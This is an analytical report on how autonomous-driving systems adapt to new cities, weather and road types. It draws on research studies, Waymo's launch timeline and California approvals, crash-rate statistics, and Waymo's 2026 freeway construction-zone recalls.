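All these tests are open-loop: the network plans a path, but the recording continues regardless. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the network's decisions, so one mistake can lead to another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran closed-loop tests in nine-second scenarios from a larger dataset. A driving policy trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenarios, compared with 55% for one trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios.

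The team then had copies of the Boston policy practise with one another in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density. This training used no recordings of local drivers. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94% after 72 hours of processor time. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36% to under 1%, which suggests that the policy had mainly lacked experience of the local road layout. Practising on Boston's map helped much less.

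Wang and colleagues adapted the policy without local driving data, but they needed recordings of Singapore drivers to measure how realistic its behaviour was. Their simulator supplied the positions of nearby vehicles, so the tests did not require detecting them with cameras. Even after adaptation, 0.7% of the scenarios involved a collision, or about one for every 21 minutes of simulated driving. The team describes its method as a tool for adaptation, not "a claim of deployment readiness".

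### Wayve's tests in new countries

Wayve, a British company, trains a single network on data from many countries and doesn't use the detailed maps that many of its competitors rely on. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that when the company took its British system to the United States, performance improved fivefold after the network had trained on 100 hours of American driving, and 40-fold after 500 hours. Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks.

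The magazine doesn't define the measure, so the 40-fold improvement could refer to interventions by the human driver, errors in an offline test or something else. It says the final performance was comparable to that in Britain, while Autonomous Vehicle International says it was "approaching" that level.

At an average of 25 mph, 500 hours of data covers 12,500 miles, half of what California requires before a company can amend a permit for ordinary cars. It is less than a hundredth of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that would show parity with human drivers on reported crashes. Wayve could therefore have adapted its system with very little data and still have had nearly all the work of demonstrating its safety left to do.

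On its first drives in Germany, with no German data, the system performed three times better than it had on its first drives in America. EV Magazine credits the greater diversity of the training data, which may be the reason, but it may also have helped that the network had already learned to drive on the right in America. Under either explanation, adapting to each new country would take less work as the system gains experience, at least if the country resembles one already in the data.

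Results from Japan support the same conclusion. EVMagz reports that performance there doubled within a month, although Japanese recordings made up only 1% of the data. The figures come from Wayve and, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), use the company's internal metric.

Wayve drove one unchanged model through 90 cities in 90 days, according to its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). It had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%). The driving took over 10,000 hours, about 110 per city, with a human supervising. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, now puts the total at more than 500 cities without local tuning.

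The trip is good evidence that one network can handle a wide range of roads. But the supervisor could prevent crashes that a safety test would need to count, and Wayve's written account does not include an intervention rate.

### Rain, snow and darkness

A change in weather can affect the sensors, the road surface and other drivers' behaviour at once. Some experiments isolate one of these effects by altering the images. Yasarla and colleagues darkened or blurred their test images and measured SparseDrive's performance with and without retraining.

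With motion blur, the average error was 0.729 metres and the collision rate 0.369%. Retraining on blurred images reduced them to 0.573 metres and 0.118%. In low light, retraining reduced the error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres but raised the collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. The paper's own method reduced both figures.

It is hard to tell how much darkness itself reduced the network's accuracy. The paper describes a significant drop in performance, but in its main results the same network had an error of 0.65 metres on ordinary images, which is worse than the low-light figure. The two tests may have used different settings.

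Darkened images also leave out much of what makes night driving difficult, such as glare from oncoming headlamps and pedestrians who become visible late. Artificial rain on a camera image would not test whether the car can stop on a wet road. Good results on altered images can help a developer choose a network, but they are only a small part of the evidence needed to show that a car can drive safely at night or in rain.

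Real recordings avoid this problem, but an experiment must also vary the weather to measure its effect. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on up to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. About 25% of the data came from wet roads, 5% from snow or ice and 9% from night-time. Because every training set had the same mixture, the study can show the effect of adding more driving of every kind, but not how much a network's performance drops in snow it wasn't trained on, or how many hours of snowy driving would restore it. Measuring that would require training networks without snow data and then adding it in stages.

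In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) withheld certain traffic situations, rather than weather, from the training data. They sorted driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto into 23 types and removed two, one of which was steering around an obstacle at high speed. A network trained on 50,000 examples did poorly on the missing types. With two million examples, it did about as well on them as on similar situations it had trained on, and better than on some.

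The network had already seen fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles, so it had to combine familiar elements. Heavy rain at night may be a similar case for a system trained on rain by day and dry nights. The result is less encouraging for snow if the training data contain none. It is also based on average path error, which could hide a dangerous interaction between rain and darkness.

### What more data and larger networks improve

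Waymo has studied how performance changes with far more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They trained 84 networks, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Each network received five seconds of traffic history and predicted the next eleven seconds for up to eight road users.

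The prediction error fell in a regular way as the team used more computing power for training. The best use of each tenfold increase in computing power was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The team suspects this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common situations.

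Larger networks also did better in closed-loop simulation, where the number of failures fell steadily as computing power increased. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Because a car could fail just by driving too slowly, the failure count measured competence more than safety.

The improvement began to level off, and a formula with a fixed minimum error fitted the results better than one in which the error keeps falling towards zero. Some of that minimum may be real unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the limited data and simplified inputs contributed. The networks received the positions of road users, road lines and traffic lights instead of images, so the study couldn't measure how well they would detect these things in fog. The team also leaves the effect of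 the geographic mix to later work. More data and larger networks therefore improved driving within Waymo's existing mixture of conditions, but this doesn't show that the improvement would transfer to new ones.

In a smaller experiment, the team removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data and trained the networks only on other road users. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. If this also holds in new cities, a company could adapt its networks to them partly by recording local traffic, but the team had only recordings from Waymo's own vehicles.

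Naumann and colleagues come closer to measuring geographic transfer, because their test drives came from areas that were absent from the training data. They measured how far the predicted position was from the human driver's after three seconds. For their smaller network, the error after h hours of training data was roughly

0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396)

on a scale where the largest error they measured is 1. At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.581. The second term shrinks as h grows, but the first stays, so no amount of additional data of this kind could reduce the error by more than about 7%. A 1% improvement would take roughly 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. These may be underestimates, since earlier forecasts by the same method were mostly too optimistic.

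A network with a larger image-processing component needed about 3,000 hours to perform as well as the smaller one did with 8,192 hours. The minimum therefore reflects the smaller network's limits as well as the task's difficulty. Neither study tested whether the larger networks would take more work to assure.

Choosing the right data can help as much as a larger network. In the Li Auto study, doubling the data reduced the average error by about 12%. Zheng and colleagues then increased the examples of one rare manoeuvre from 4,972 to 21,836, while keeping the total at two million, and the error for that manoeuvre fell by 33%. At the general rate of improvement, the same gain would have taken about eight times as much data overall. A developer that knows where its system is weak can therefore adapt it with relatively little new driving.

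The three studies found different trends in closed-loop performance. On simulated highways, Naumann and colleagues' car drove further before leaving the road as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. In the Li Auto tests, safety and comfort improved more slowly as the data grew. Waymo found no such early plateau, possibly because its networks received ready-made descriptions of traffic instead of having to interpret simulated images. Small steering errors may also have carried the other cars into positions that no human demonstration covered. A developer who sees a plateau has to find out whether the driving network or the simulator is causing it.

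### How simulation makes rare events common

A simulator lets a developer test in snow without waiting for winter, but dangerous events are as rare in ordinary simulated traffic as in real traffic. If another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and the vehicle under test crashes in 2% of those cases, it would take 100 million encounters to see about 20 crashes. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events happen more often and then corrects the results for the change.

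If the simulator makes the dangerous move happen once in ten encounters, 10,000 encounters are enough. The move is then 10,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The corrected rate is still one crash in five million encounters. In general, the weight of each crash is the probability of that sequence of events in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

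The hard part is deciding which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to make these choices. Most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, so the team trained the network only on the critical ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

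On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to a set precision took 190 million runs of 400 metres each in ordinary traffic, but only 91,000 in the accelerated version. This reduced the distance driven from about 47 million miles to about 23,000, a speed-up of roughly 2,100 times. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated version, but their weights varied, so each crash added less information to the estimate. Across its experiments, the team reports speed-ups between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. It also tested a real car on tracks with virtual surrounding traffic.

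Unlike the transfer experiments, this method directly reduces the work of demonstrating safety, because it estimates a crash rate. The estimate applies to the traffic the simulator represents. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common in a new city as the developer assumed, the corrected rate of crashes from them will be a third of the true rate. An event the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on the road.

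### What generative world models add

A generative world model is a network that has learned to produce realistic scenes and continue them as the car moves. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that generates camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the car's route in a recorded drive. They can also create events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a test that includes lidar data.

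EVMagz reports that Wayve's GAIA-3, another recent model, reduced the rejection rate for synthetic tests about fivefold, and that simulated driving matched real driving more closely in early internal tests.

These models make examples of rare conditions much easier to produce, which helps with adaptation and with the search for failures. They are less useful for establishing how safe a car is. An engineer can generate a flooded street, but this doesn't show how often the fleet will meet one, and the accelerated method needs that frequency. The engineer also has to know whether the car would have reacted the same way to a real flood. The Decoder noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement.

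### Checking the simulator in each new condition

A developer that uses simulation in a safety case has to show that the simulated results match reality closely enough to support the claim. The table lists what the developer would have to check before using a simulator to add heavy rain at night.

| Part of the simulator | What to compare with reality | What heavy rain at night may change |
|---|---|---|
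| Sensor data | How often the network misses or invents objects | Reflections, water on lenses, weaker lidar signals |
| Other road users | Speeds, gaps and reactions | Drivers slow down and notice hazards later |
| The car's own motion | Braking and steering | The tyres have less grip |
| Frequency of events | Traffic records from the same conditions | Some dangerous events become more common |

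A simulator can be checked by recreating real encounters in it and seeing whether the network makes the same mistakes. This is a better check than whether the images look realistic, because a network may respond to details that people don't notice. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians on real rainy nights. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 real encounters. The simulator can then generate millions more, but the first 1,500 have to be collected in real rain.

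Repeating this check for each of the 24 combinations of road, weather and light from the earlier example would require about 36,500 real encounters. The developer could reduce that number by showing that some combinations affect the sensors in the same way. Tests of the planning software need fewer such checks because they don't depend on realistic images. Snow could change every row of the table. A suburb with similar streets would mainly require new traffic frequencies, and more cars on the same roads would require little new validation.

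World models are most attractive where real data are scarce, but developers also have the least data for checking them there. Waymo's model, for instance, uses knowledge from ordinary video to generate lidar data, so it can simulate a snowstorm even if the fleet has recorded few of them. Only real lidar recordings can show whether the simulated snow scatters the laser light correctly. If the developer also trains its driving network on the generated storms, the network may learn the simulator's mistakes and then pass a simulated test that contains the same ones. The developer therefore has to keep some real snowstorm recordings out of the training data for both the simulator and the driving network, and use them for testing.

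## The record of robotaxi and truck expansion

Experiments suggest that a driving network can adapt to a new city with fairly little local data. An operator that has already entered many cities should then need less time for each new one, unless demonstrating safety takes as long as before. Waymo has run a driverless public service since 2020, so its launch dates are the longest record for checking whether this has happened.

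A Waymo launch usually has four steps. Employees first map the streets and supervise the car from behind the wheel. The car then drives without a driver, either empty or carrying employees. Next, Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app can order a ride. *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026) describes an extra stage in Denver, where the employee moved to the passenger seat before leaving the car.

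| Metropolitan area | Local testing | First driverless operation | First public riders | Open to everyone | What was new in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | Nov 2017 | Nov 2019 | Oct 2020 | Everything; wide, dry suburban roads |
| San Francisco | 2021 | Mar 2022 | Aug 2023 | Jun 2024 | Steep hills, dense traffic, fog |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | Mar 2024 | Nov 2024 | Little, apart from the city's size |
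| Austin | 2023 | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | Little; rides through Uber's app |
| Atlanta | 2024 | By Jun 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2025 | More frequent rain |
| Miami | Early 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | Tropical downpours |
| Orlando | 2025 | After 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | Little |
| Dallas | 2025 | After 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 | Little |
| Houston | 2025 | After 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 | Little |
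| San Antonio | 2025 | After 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | Little |
| Nashville | 2025 | By Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 25 Jun 2026 | Occasional snow and ice |
| Denver | Sep 2025 | Jul–Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 | Waiting list | Regular snow |
| San Diego | Late 2025 | Jul–Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | Little |
| Tampa | Late 2025 | Jul–Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | Little |
| Las Vegas | Late 2025 | Jul 2026 | 14 Sep 2026 | Waiting list | Crowded casino district |

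Many of the recent dates come from Waymo's announcements, and Tesla North's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service to 5 Major U.S. Cities* (2025) gives the day of the Miami start. The testing column gives the start of the campaign that led to the service, which was not always Waymo's first visit. Waymo had tested in Austin in 2015, for example, and sent cars to San Diego and Las Vegas early in 2025. For San Francisco and Los Angeles, the date listed for the first public riders is when Waymo received permission to charge fares, though some people rode free earlier. The last column is a rough judgement based on each area's roads and climate.

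Traffic drives on the right in every area in the table. Waymo plans services in London, Tokyo and Singapore, but none had opened to the public by the autumn of 2026, so its record does not yet show how long the switch to driving on the left takes.

### Why counts of Waymo's cities differ

As of December 2026, Waymo carries public riders in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14 at the beginning of September, and Waymo added Las Vegas two weeks later. In mid-November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported 13 operating areas, probably leaving out Denver and Las Vegas, where riders still needed an invitation.

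Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16 areas on the day that service began, possibly treating San Jose as separate from San Francisco. Reports also use "open to the public" both when Waymo starts admitting people gradually and when it opens to everyone. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported in September that anyone could hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, while Waymo was still admitting people gradually. San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone six weeks later, according to *From the road* (2026), a series of short posts by Waymo.

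### Which intervals have shrunk

The time between steps has changed unevenly. The table below leaves out Atlanta and Nashville, whose first driverless dates are too uncertain.

| Metropolitan area | Local testing to driverless | Driverless to first public riders | First public riders to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1 to 2 years | 24 months | 11 months |
| San Francisco | About a year | 17 months | 10 months |
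| Los Angeles | Up to a year | About 12 months | 8 months |
| Austin | Up to about a year | 12 months | None |
| Miami | About 10 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Orlando, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | Under a year | 3 months at most | 2 to 8 months |
| Denver | 10 to 11 months | Under 2 months | Still on a waiting list |
| San Diego, Tampa | About 8 months | Under 2 months | 6 weeks |
| Las Vegas | About 8 months | About 2 months | Still on a waiting list |

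Waymo's wait between starting driverless operation in a city and carrying the first public riders fell from two years to about two months. Local testing before the first driverless trip has shortened much less. It took a year or less in Los Angeles and Austin, about ten months in Miami and Denver, and eight months in the latest group of cities. A new city still takes Waymo roughly ten months to a year from the start of local testing to the first public rider.

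The last interval, from first riders to opening to everyone, shows no clear trend. Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio all used the same company's software and admitted their first riders on 24 February 2026, but they opened to everyone 50, 161, 177 and 232 days later, respectively. The safety of the driving may explain some of the difference, but so may the number of available cars, local demand or the readiness of an airport. San Antonio, for instance, opened to everyone on the day its airport service began.

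### How Waymo prepares a new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes one method for every new city. The company compares the system's driving there with a proven baseline and looks for anything peculiar to the city. If necessary, engineers refine the software to handle those peculiarities, validate it through driving and simulation, and distribute the changes in regular releases.

Suppose the human supervisor has to correct the software about once every 10,000 miles in an established city. If the software performed equally well in a new area, engineers would expect about ten corrections in 100,000 miles there. Chance alone would produce 17 or more less than 3% of the time, so a count of 17 would give them good reason to look for a local cause, such as an unusual kind of traffic signal or a junction that local drivers handle in their own way.

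The method is efficient because corrections, unlike injury crashes, are common enough to compare after a modest amount of driving. The comparison can show that the car drives differently in the new city, but most of the evidence that it rarely injures people has to come from other cities and from simulation. Waymo's twelve review criteria still apply before the release goes into service.

According to the filing to California's utilities regulator, staff also study a new area's driving habits and traffic laws, and Waymo updates the software before its cars drive there. So a new city can lead to a new release even if its roads and weather are the same as the last city's, and that release then goes to every other city too.

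According to Waymo, the local peculiarities that need attention "are becoming fewer with every city". This is plausible, since a system that has learned the horizontal traffic lights of one Texan city doesn't have to learn them again in the next. But Waymo gives no count of peculiarities for any city, and the dates offer only mixed support. Engineers find and fix most of these problems during local testing, so having fewer of them should have made that testing much shorter. Instead, most of the time saved came after the car was driving without a human.

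The claim could still be true. A car may stay in supervised testing because its depot is unfinished or because the company wants to launch several cities together. The number of engineers working on a city can also fall sharply even if testing still takes eight months. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many local problems each city had, and how many miles and staff hours it took to find and fix them.

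### Engineering time and approval time in California

A paid driverless service in California needs approval from the DMV and then from the Public Utilities Commission. The commission reviews how the company protects its passengers, including how riders identify the right car, reach a human for help and stay safe if someone threatens them. The dates in this table come from the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), except the date of the first DMV permit, which comes from Waymo's filing.

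| Territory | DMV approval | Filing with the commission | Commission decision | Days from filing to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 30 Sep 2021 (first permit) | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Part of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
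| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas; the Ojai vehicle | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

Waymo's filing dates the 2025 decision to 1 May, which would make that review 36 days long. The first review was a special case because it went to the commissioners. Staff could decide the later ones if Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met rules the commission had already made.

The 2026 review took almost five times as long as the 2024 review and was about the service rather than the driving itself. On 1 May, after 93 days, staff asked how Waymo keeps children from riding alone and how it protects riders when its service breaks down. San Diego's transit agency had raised the second issue in its protest, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo replied within two weeks. Staff issued their decision 78 days after a second, shortened protest period closed.

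From 21 November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to drive without a human in San Diego. On 8 July 2026, 229 days later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the company would soon begin to do so. Waymo did not need the commission's passenger approval to run empty cars, so these dates do not show that the commission delayed San Diego by half a year. Waymo spent those months on its own preparations or on other cities.

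Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego about two and a half weeks after the commission's decision. It opened to riders the same day in Denver and Tampa, where it needed no decision from California. The long review may therefore have delayed the San Diego launch by only a few weeks, although Waymo could have planned its preparations around the expected date. Waymo received the same approvals for Sacramento but still had no public service there by late October.

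In San Francisco, 17 months passed between the first driverless rides for employees and permission to charge the public. The commission's first review took nearly eight of those months. Without it, the interval would have been about nine months, so part of the apparent acceleration in later cities comes from the absence of that review. The dates don't show how long the DMV took to examine each application, and subtracting that time would further reduce the share of the interval attributable to engineering.

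### Other explanations for faster launches

Texas offers a fairer comparison because none of its launches needed approvals like California's. Waymo took 12 months to go from driverless operation to public riders in Austin, but at most three in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. This is the best evidence in the record that Waymo has become faster at the same task, though in Austin it also had to connect its service to Uber's app.

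Vehicle supply can delay a city's launch even after the engineering work is finished. Waymo ordered about 3,500 Jaguars, the last of which entered service during 2026, so further growth depended on the new Ojai. In August, AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) put the number of Ojais in commercial service at about 300. Waymo opened in Las Vegas a few weeks later with a few dozen cars, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The timing of that launch may reflect vehicle supply more than the difficulty of driving on the city's streets.

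Preparing cities in parallel also shortens the time between launches without reducing the work in each city. If a city takes a year to prepare, a company that starts ten at once each year instead of one will open ten a year, but it will need more staff, cars and depots. Waymo admitted its first public riders in two metropolitan areas in 2025 and in ten in 2026. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes the February launch as the company's first public opening in several cities at once.

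A company can also start with the easiest places. Nine of the ten areas that opened in 2026 have little or no snow, and several share a state, with the same traffic law and similar road design. Waymo has yet to open in most of the cold cities. Boston, Chicago, Minneapolis and New York are on its list of future cities, though some of the delay there is legal. If the remaining cities are harder, the average time per city could rise again even if Waymo's methods keep improving.

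Waymo's expansion into Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas comes close to a controlled comparison. eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* reports that the company announced its plans for all three together in late 2025. Waymo already had an engineering base near Detroit and years of experience on Michigan's icy roads. San Diego and Las Vegas had public riders about ten months later, but Detroit, which has hard winters, still had none at the end of October 2026. Snow is the obvious explanation, but demand and the supply of vehicles could also have delayed Detroit.

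### New conditions have arrived more slowly than new places

Waymo's service area grew nearly ninefold, from about 218 square miles in February 2024 to about 1,890 in October 2026. The company can now expand quickly in cities it already serves, which have depots, trained fire crews and a record of local driving. Its October expansion added nearly 250 square miles across five cities, about as much as Tesla's whole service area in Houston, as Lambert points out. The average of about 50 square miles per city was about twice the 24 square miles that Waymo then served in Las Vegas.

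Waymo took much longer to open freeways to the public than to open new cities. It opened to everyone in Phoenix in October 2020 but did not offer public riders freeway trips until November 2025. During those five years it added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Employees had been riding on Phoenix freeways without a human driver since January 2024. The gap between driverless operation and public rides was therefore about 22 months for freeways, compared with two or three months for a new city in the latest launches.

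Even after that, Waymo did not always offer freeway trips when it opened in a new city. It opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, but only on ordinary streets. In *From the road* (2026), the company announced that it would soon test driverless cars on the city's freeways, the final step before carrying public riders there. Aguilar Prieto reports that by mid-November Waymo had allowed freeway driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Miami and Austin. It then suspended freeway trips everywhere after an order from California.

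Expansion into snow has taken longer still. In *From the road* (2025), Waymo cited years of winter experience in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada when it announced its arrival in Denver. Its approved domain in California nevertheless excludes widespread snow and ice on the roadway. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September, before its first winter with riders there. That launch shows that Waymo was ready for Denver's streets in warm weather, but provides no evidence that it was ready for them in winter.

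These delays fit the distinction that the safety standards draw between service area and variety of conditions, but assurance may not have caused them. Freeway driving required new manoeuvres as well as new evidence, and a company may also choose to open more cities first because they bring in more customers. Still, Waymo was able to add several cities while its work to add one new kind of road, freeways, was still unfinished.

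### Trucks, Tesla and a Chinese operator

Aurora, the self-driving truck company, widened its domain in a different order. It began hauling freight without human drivers between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, by day and in good weather. It added night driving about three months later and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, in October. Approval for rain and strong wind came in early 2026.

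Aurora was thus adding conditions on roads it already knew. Adding night driving took about three months and bad weather most of a year, but these intervals do not measure the work either, because Aurora had driven the route with human supervisors for years, including at night. Its lidar also detects objects in the dark, so darkness affects its system less than one that relies on cameras, but rain weakens lidar signals. Adding night or rain to a permit can therefore involve quite different amounts of work for companies with different sensors.

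A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the computer continued to do all the driving. The trucks still met the usual definition of driverless operation as long as the observer was not responsible for taking over, but an outsider looking into the cab would have had trouble telling the observer from a safety driver.

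Tesla's approach should make new cities particularly easy to add. The company holds that cameras and a single network, trained on a huge number of customers' drives, are a general solution that needs no detailed map of each city. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. By November 2026, it operated without an employee in that seat in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still had a human supervisor.

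Tesla reached eight cities in about a year and a half. That is fast, and it supports the claim that the system can drive in many places with little local preparation. But all eight cities are in two warm states, so the expansion hasn't tested the system in snow or required approvals like California's. Customers have used the supervised version of Tesla's software across the whole country, far beyond the areas where Tesla lets it drive alone. For a general driving system, most of the remaining work is showing that it needs no human supervision.

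WeRide, a Chinese company, shows the same gap on an international scale. It has deployed vehicles in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, but holds driverless permits in at most nine of those countries. In Abu Dhabi, it began carrying passengers with a safety operator in late 2021 and started its commercial driverless service four years later, in November 2025. Much of that time went into testing and creating the region's first such permit, so the interval is a poor forecast for WeRide's next city. It does show that a company's time to enter a city depends heavily on which milestone it uses. Vehicles can start running with a safety operator within weeks of arriving, so a company that counts to that point will report a far shorter time than one that counts to the first driverless ride.

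### How long a new city takes to produce its own safety record

An operator can open a city quickly if it relies on safety results from elsewhere. Waymo reports that, over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

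These figures combine data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and exclude the ten areas that opened to the public in 2026. The comparison also uses human crash rates on surface streets, according to Waymo's January filing, so it gives little information about freeways.

Waymo's announced figures imply approximate crash rates. The company says it avoided 841 injury crashes over 270 million miles. If that is 82% of the injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. The rates are then about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.68 for Waymo.

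A combined rate can hide poor performance in one city. If one of the five cities accounted for 5% of the miles and Waymo did no better there than human drivers, the overall reduction would still be 82% if the reduction in the other four were about 86%. Poor performance in a small city that had just opened would be even easier to miss.

The alternative is to wait for the new city's own record. In March 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,330 miles each. At that rate, 40 cars in a new city would drive about 53,000 miles a week. The table uses this figure to estimate how long it would take to gather three kinds of evidence, assuming human drivers crash as often in the new city as in the five older ones.

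| What the local record should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time with 40 cars | Time with 400 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 1.25 million | 5 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Less than twice Waymo's injury crash rate in the older cities | 13.3 million | Almost 5 years | 6 months |
| A death rate no higher than that of human drivers | 275 million | 99 years | 10 years |

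The test in the first row allows at most one injury crash in 1.25 million miles, and the test in the second allows at most 11 in 13.3 million. A car that drives as well as it does in the older cities would have about an 80% chance of passing each test. The last row uses the zero-failure rule, so it assumes no deaths.

The first result comes fairly soon because Waymo's crash rate is so far below the human one. The second takes ten times as long, but it matters more for transfer of evidence because it shows whether the car drives about as safely in the new city as in the old ones. Waymo's cars could crash twice as often in the new city as in the old ones and still look much safer than human drivers.

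If 40 cars had operated in Las Vegas since the 14 September opening, they would have driven about 620,000 miles by early December, half the mileage the easiest test requires. Tesla's cars had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October. Divided equally among the eight cities where they run driverless, that would be just over 400,000 miles per city, also too few for a separate result in most of them.

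A larger fleet produces evidence sooner, but it also exposes more people to risk while the result is uncertain. With 400 cars, Waymo could learn within six months whether its injury crash rate in a new city was less than twice its usual rate. If the rate were as high as that of human drivers, those cars would have about 50 injury crashes in that time, instead of the nine expected at the usual rate. A smaller fleet would have about as many crashes over the same distance, but the company would have years to notice the problem and stop.

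## What failed after the domain was widened

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025. A year later it had withdrawn them in every city because its cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction. Three other failures at Waymo help to interpret this one: a car drove into floodwater, several cars passed stopped school buses, and many cars blocked San Francisco junctions during a power cut.

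A failure after an expansion can have different causes, and each requires different assurance work. If a new kind of road brings triggering conditions that the old roads did not have, the developer needs more analysis and testing before it widens the ODD. If a growing fleet encounters rare events that were inside the ODD all along, monitoring has to grow with the fleet even when the ODD stays the same. If the company repaired a known fault without checking the repair well enough, each release needs more testing, wherever the cars drive.

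Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls are usually software updates or restrictions on where the cars may go. A recall covers every vehicle that could have the fault, so a recall of 4,000 cars may follow a dozen incidents.

### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

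Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, at first for a limited but growing number of riders. Freeway trips were also available in Miami by May 2026. The first incident in the later recall happened 150 days after the launch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Public freeway rides begin |
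| 11 April 2026 | One car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do so in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
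| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
| 29 July | Waymo announces the return of public freeway rides |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

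Waymo describes the two types of spring incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones that the road authority had planned. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

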